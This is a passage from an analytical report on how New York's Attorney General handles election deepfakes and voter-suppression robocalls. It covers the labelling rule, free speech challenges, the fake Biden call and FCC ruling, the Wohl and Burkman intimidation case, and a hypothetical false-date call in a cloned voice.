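The rule exempts satire, parody and genuine news reporting. It also gives some protection to websites and publications that carry material supplied by others. The satire exemption is likely to cause the most argument, because a campaign can claim that almost any fake of an opponent was a joke.

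A candidate whose voice or likeness appears in an unlabelled fake can enforce the rule by asking a court to stop the fake's distribution and award legal costs. The State Board of Elections is responsible for enforcing the part of the Election Law that contains the rule. OAG accepts complaints about unlabelled fakes, but it does not appear to have brought a case under the rule.

In the 2026 race for governor, the Republican challenger, Bruce Blakeman, posted a video that may have violated the law. It used AI to recreate the voices of Governor Hochul and another elected official saying things that neither had said. City & State (2026) reported that the original post carried no disclaimer. If Blakeman's own campaign made the video, he could hardly have denied knowing that it was artificial, so a case would probably have depended on whether the video was realistic enough to fool a reasonable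 person and whether it was satire.

Even a proper label may not do much. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group pointed out that casual viewers sometimes miss the warnings (Horner, 2026, in *Election 2026 Hits the Homestretch*). In her 2026 budget, Hochul proposed banning AI attack ads that use a person's likeness without consent, but in October OAG's guide still described the law as requiring labels.

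### The free speech objection

The First Amendment protects much false political speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely because it is false. The government also can't coerce a private company into suppressing protected speech. The Court applied that principle in *NRA v. Vullo*, three months before James sent her letter. It held unanimously that the National Rifle Association had plausibly accused New York's former financial regulator of coercing insurers into cutting ties with the group.

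The case against the August letter follows from this. James can subpoena and sue the companies, and she wrote to them about "misinformation", which includes a lot of lawful speech. A company that wants to stay on good terms with her might remove more political posts than any law requires. The people who wrote them would probably never find out why the posts had disappeared, so they could not challenge the removals in court.

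OAG does not appear to have answered this objection publicly, but it has a fairly good defence. James reportedly asked questions, sought a meeting and made no threats. Under *Vullo*, officials may still try to persuade. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, the Court held that people who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts lacked standing, because they could not show that government pressure had caused those removals or would cause future ones. Nobody has publicly traced a removed post to James's letter. The objection would be much stronger if she had asked for specific posts to come down or linked the companies' answers to an investigation.

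Laws that restrict deepfakes directly are more vulnerable to legal challenge, as *Kohls v. Bonta* showed in California. Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody, challenged two state laws in September 2024. AB 2839 restricted deceptive election content. AB 2655 would require large platforms to remove political deepfakes during a set period before elections, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024). Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, AB 2839 under the First Amendment and AB 2655 under Section 230.

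New York's labelling rule is easier to defend. It doesn't require anyone to remove anything. It also exempts parody, which makes it less vulnerable to Mendez's objection that California's label was so large it could drown out a parody's message. But the state would still have to justify forcing speakers to add words to their political messages, though Mendez's rulings do not bind courts in New York.

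Hochul's proposed ban would have been closer to the California laws. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, told WSHU (2026) that "offensive speech is constitutionally protected" whether a person or an AI produces it. In the same report, Benji Federman, a county Republican chair, objected that AI helps candidates who can't afford the consultants their opponents use.

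James is also the defendant in *X Corp. v. James*, which X filed in June 2025 over the state's Stop Hiding Hate Act. The act requires large social media companies to report to her office on how they moderate content such as hate speech and disinformation. She asked for similar information in August 2024, but under the act a company can be fined for withholding it. X argues that the state is forcing it to speak on controversial subjects and pressing it to moderate as the state prefers. It relies on a 2024 appeals court ruling against similar parts of a California law.

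The office's position on this kind of law is clearer from *Volokh v. James*, an earlier challenge to a state law on hateful conduct online. The office argued that the law regulated companies' conduct and required only disclosure, without banning speech. A federal judge disagreed and blocked the law in February 2023. On appeal, the Second Circuit asked New York's highest court in 2025 to clarify what the law requires. A win for X would weaken the state's power to demand such reports but leave the labelling rule in place.

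### What AI fakes did to elections

After the 2024 elections, researchers found many fakes but little evidence that these had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found that half of the cases they examined from elections around the world were not meant to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably altered the American result, but cautioned that data on its effects were scarce. OpenAI said, according to NBC Miami, that none of the election-related operations it had disrupted attracted "viral engagement".

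These findings suggest that fakes are unlikely to swing a national election, but they are weaker evidence about local races. A fake about one polling place could keep a few hundred people from voting without going viral, and it would be easy to miss in a study of well-known cases.

The evidence that campaigns used deepfakes in 2026 is stronger than the evidence that the deepfakes affected votes. CyberScoop reported before the midterms that campaigns were using deepfakes of their opponents, and Blakeman's video is a New York example. Counts of videos or views don't measure the effect on votes, so researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see a fake.

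## Robocalls, the fake Biden call and the case the office won

OAG has won a court case over election robocalls, but those calls did not use AI. Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, two right-wing political operatives, sent them in 2020, with a hired actress reading the script. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received the best-known AI robocall, a recording in Joe Biden's cloned voice. OAG did not sue over that call. Its known part in the response was as a member of a task force that sent a warning letter.

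### The fake Biden call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, sent the recording two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. The fake Biden told Democrats to "save" their vote for November, saying that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. About 10,000 calls went out, and perhaps many more, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* of 27 March 2025. The caller ID falsely showed a number linked to a well-known former leader of the state's Democratic Party.

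On 6 February 2024 the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force wrote to Life Corporation, one of the companies behind the calls. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Issues Bipartisan Warning* (2024) describes the task force as a bipartisan group of 51 attorneys general. It does not list the members, but the number matches the 50 states plus the District of Columbia.

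The letter told Life Corporation to stop any unlawful calls. If it didn't, the attorneys general warned, it might be violating state consumer protection laws and two federal ones:

- The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice.
- The Truth in Caller ID Act bans callers from faking their number in order to defraud or cause harm.

The task force had firmer grounds than the coalition that later wrote to xAI, because it had investigated the calls itself, while the coalition relied on outside reports. The task force's findings were still allegations. New Hampshire's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter the same day to the company the task force had accused.

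### What the FCC ruling changed

Two days later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, published a ruling that cloned voices are "artificial" under the TCPA, which does not define the word. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), classifies them this way because nobody is actually speaking the words. Callers who use a cloned voice therefore need the recipient's prior consent, unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies. They must also say at the start who is responsible for the call.

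Twenty-six State Attorneys General had asked for this on 16 January, days before the fake Biden call. They worried that the FCC might treat an advanced AI voice as equivalent to a live human agent, which would have let companies make such calls without consent. James did not sign, though that doesn't mean she disagreed. The ruling gives New York the same powers as the states that signed.

The FCC's ruling still lets callers use AI-generated voices in robocalls if they follow the TCPA's rules, as JD Supra pointed out, although the agency announced in a news release that it had made such voices illegal. Under one exemption, a non-commercial caller, such as a political campaign, can make up to three prerecorded calls to a home landline in any 30 days without consent. Calls to mobile phones have no such exemption.

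A state attorney general can sue in federal court over a pattern of unlawful calls to the state's residents. She can ask the court to stop the calls and to award either the residents' actual losses or $500 per violation. The court can triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully.

The ruling probably matters most for AI that holds a live conversation, because the TCPA already covered prerecorded messages, whether the voice was human or AI-generated. The fake Biden message was prerecorded. In 2023 the FCC imposed a $5.1 million penalty on Wohl and Burkman under the same act for calls that used a recorded human voice.

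### What happened to Kramer and the telephone companies

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It based the fine on the fake caller ID, not the cloned voice, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

Kramer then lost a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters who received the call. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). The League of Women Voters reported that the judge also permanently barred him from running deceptive robocall campaigns that intimidate voters. Kramer called the suit a publicity stunt and said he would not pay the voters or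 the FCC.

The acquittal and the civil judgment are compatible, since the civil claims involved different laws and a lower burden of proof. But the judgment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kramer never appeared in the civil case and the court accepted the plaintiffs' allegations as true without testing them. All three voters had realised that the call was fake, and they all voted.

The telephone companies settled. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo Telecom, which it accused of transmitting the calls, and in August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. Life Corporation and a related firm, Voice Broadcasting Corporation, argued that they had not "initiated" the calls under the TCPA, according to the National Law Review. After the court refused to dismiss the case, they accepted a consent judgment. The League of Women Voters said they acknowledged that the message "had the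 potential to intimidate voters" and promised a compliance plan to keep such messages off their systems. That plan may prevent more fake calls than the judgment against Kramer, because the firms can stop a message before it reaches anyone.

### The Wohl and Burkman calls

On 26 August 2020 Wohl and Burkman's recording went to 85,307 phone numbers, mostly in large cities. The speaker introduced herself as "Tamika Taylor" from Project 1599, supposedly a civil rights organisation. She claimed that voting by mail would put people's details in a public database, which police would use to track down people with old warrants and credit card companies would use to collect debts. She also claimed that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wanted the records to track people for mandatory vaccines.

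According to the full ruling in *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*, available on FindLaw, 5,494 of the numbers had New York area codes. An area code doesn't show where a phone's owner lives or whether anyone listened, though accounts of the case often report the figure as 5,500 New Yorkers.

The National Coalition on Black Civic Participation and several voters sued in October 2020. Less than two weeks later, Judge Victor Marrero ordered Wohl and Burkman to stop the calls and send new ones telling recipients that the first message was false. OAG joined the case in May 2021. It sought $2.75 million in penalties and forfeited profits, according to Democracy Docket's *New York National Robocall Voter Intimidation Challenge*. That equals 5,500 calls at $500 each, the maximum penalty under one of the state laws OAG cited.

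In March 2023, Marrero ruled for OAG and the other plaintiffs on every claim. He ruled without a trial because he found no genuine dispute about the important facts. In April 2024, a week before a jury was due to consider remedies, Wohl and Burkman agreed to a consent decree.

They accepted a $1 million judgment, shared between OAG, the coalition and the individual plaintiffs. It would rise to $1.25 million if they failed to pay at least $105,000 by the end of 2024 and did not correct this within 30 days, according to Our Time Press' *AG James Secures Relief from Conspiracy Theorists*. But Democracy Docket's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement With 2020 Robocall Perpetrators* put the amount they had to pay at $393,000. It seems they could settle the debt for much less than $1 million if they paid on time.

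### The claims OAG won

The New York Attorney General's *Complaint in Intervention* (2021) made six claims, three under federal law and three under state law.

| Law | What OAG had to show | Is a threat or intimidation necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Voting Rights Act of 1965, section 11(b) | The defendants intimidated, threatened or coerced voters, or tried to | Yes |
| Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871 | At least two people conspired to use force, intimidation or threats against people lawfully taking part in a federal election | Yes |
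| Civil Rights Act of 1957, section 131(b) | The defendants intimidated voters, or tried to, for the purpose of interfering with their right to vote | Yes |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 40-c | The defendants discriminated against or harassed people exercising their civil rights, because of race or another protected characteristic | No |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 9 | The defendants hindered a citizen's vote "by force of arms, malice, menacing, or otherwise" | Unclear |
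| Executive Law 63(12) | The defendants committed repeated fraud or illegality in business | No |

Of these, only section 40-c required a racial motive. Wohl and Burkman argued that the Ku Klux Klan Act also required one, and that the individual plaintiffs couldn't sue because they were all white. Marrero replied that the two men were relying on the act's equal protection clause, which does require a racial motive, but that the clause in this case protects anyone lawfully taking part in a federal election.

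The racial motive was easy to prove. Wohl had suggested sending the recording to "black neighborhoods" in several cities. After the calls went out, Burkman wrote to him that he was "getting angry black call backs" and that the idea had been great.

The emails also proved intent, which the 1957 act requires but section 11(b) does not. For the 63(12) claim, OAG could show that the calls were part of a business because Burkman had paid for them through his lobbying firm. Marrero found both illegality and fraud under 63(12), so the false claims about voting by mail would have been enough to violate that law even without a threat.

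### Why the court treated the calls as intimidation

Marrero asked whether a reasonable person who knew the context would take the message as a threat of injury meant to discourage voting. The injury could be legal, financial or physical, and he found all three in the script's threats of arrest, debt collection and forced vaccination. This was enough even though nobody on the recording threatened violence and Wohl and Burkman did not say they would do anything to voters themselves. He reasoned that the threat was particularly strong for Black voters because of the history of discrimination in policing and lending and of forced medical experiments.

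The plaintiffs' reactions supported this. Gene Steinberg, who had an old nonviolent conviction, had planned to vote by mail during the pandemic but went to the polls instead. He later took himself off the voter roll. Andrea Sferes had medical debts and worried that collectors would get her details. The defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs had all voted, but the federal laws also prohibit attempts, so OAG did not have to prove that the calls kept anyone from voting.

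Others think section 11(b) should be read more narrowly. In the New Hampshire case, the Coolidge Reagan Foundation's *Response in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Objections* (2024) said Congress had aimed the provision at racist political violence, and the plaintiffs were using it against their opponents' political expression. The provision's history supports that account of why Congress acted, but its wording is broader. Marrero cited a House report saying that the intimidation need not be racially motivated.

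Courts also disagree about who can sue under section 11(b). Marrero allowed private plaintiffs to sue, while the New Hampshire court assumed they could without deciding the point. Some judges think Congress left enforcement to the U.S. Attorney General. If that view prevailed, it could also bar state attorneys general from suing.

### The free speech defence

Wohl and Burkman said the recording was political speech about a controversial subject, and at most "rhetorical hyperbole". Marrero disagreed for two main reasons.

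First, Marrero held that the calls were "true threats", which the First Amendment does not protect. This is the more debatable part of the ruling, since the recording warned of what other people would do. He relied on precedent that a threat can be implied and that the speaker need not intend to carry it out.

Three months later, in *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in such cases must show that the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk of sounding threatening. *Counterman* was a criminal case, and Wohl and Burkman's emails would probably have met its standard. But OAG may now find it harder to win a case like theirs on listeners' reactions alone.

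Second, Marrero held that the state could restrict the message even if it was not a threat, because it made false claims about easily checked facts. Douglas Kellner, co-chair of New York's Board of Elections, said the supposed database did not exist in New York. Justin Grimmer, a Stanford political scientist, found no evidence for any of the three warnings. The defendants offered a former police investigator as their expert, but Marrero excluded most of his opinions because the investigator lacked the relevant expertise.

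Marrero also distinguished lies about how to vote from arguments about whom to vote for. Wohl and Burkman had sent another robocall urging Black voters to support Kanye West, which Marrero regarded as political speech. He drew on an early ruling in *United States v. Mackey*, the prosecution of a man who posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. An appeals court overturned Mackey's conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy, not because the posts were protected speech.

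### What the court record proves

OAG could not have established most of this through its alerts. Phone records showed how many calls the two men made, emails showed why they made them, and both admitted in court that the calls were theirs. The men had lawyers, an expert and a chance to contest each claim, none of which an alert provides.

The record doesn't show how many people the calls kept from voting, and because the case settled, no jury set damages. Other judges don't have to follow Marrero's ruling, but they may find it persuasive. The plaintiffs in the fake Biden case relied on it, according to Granite Post's *Misleading robocalls prompts lawsuit from League of Women Voters* (2024).

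### A false election date in a cloned voice

Suppose someone clones Governor Hochul's voice and sends a recording to 5,000 New Yorkers' mobile phones without their consent. It says the election has moved from Tuesday to Wednesday.

The TCPA would be OAG's simplest option because OAG would not have to prove that the caller made a threat or lied. At $500 a call, the damages would come to $2.5 million, or up to $7.5 million if the caller knowingly broke the law. If the calls went to landlines instead, the caller might be covered by the exemption for non-commercial calls. OAG could also use the Truth in Caller ID Act if the caller had faked the number to cause harm.

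The three federal voting laws would be much harder to use. A false date can make people miss the vote, but it doesn't threaten them. Even in the fake Biden call case, the closest comparison, the judge relied on fear. He said the message was meant to make voters "fearful" that voting in the primary could dilute or invalidate their vote in November, according to Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs. OAG would have a far stronger case if the fake Hochul also said police would check for warrants at the polls on Tuesday.

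State law offers more grounds for a case. Under section 63(12), deception is enough if the calls were part of a business, such as a consultant's work for a client. Section 40-c would apply if the caller chose the targets by race. Section 9 might apply because it includes the words "or otherwise", but Marrero relied on malice and menace, so he did not decide whether deception alone is enough.

The John R. Lewis Voting Rights Act of New York, passed in 2022, fills most of the gap. It created Section 17-212 of the Election Law, which prohibits knowingly using a deceptive communication that interferes with anyone's vote. OAG can sue under this section without proving a threat, a racial motive or business activity. OAG could not have used it against Wohl and Burkman, whose calls were made two years before the law passed, and does not appear to have used it against an AI fake since.

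The court can also order extra time to vote, which would be worth more than damages to someone who missed the election because of a fake call.

A free speech defence would probably fail. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states can ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

OAG's main difficulty would be finding the caller in time. In 2020, Burkman's own number appeared on the caller ID, but the court still did not order the corrective calls until two months later, six days before the election.
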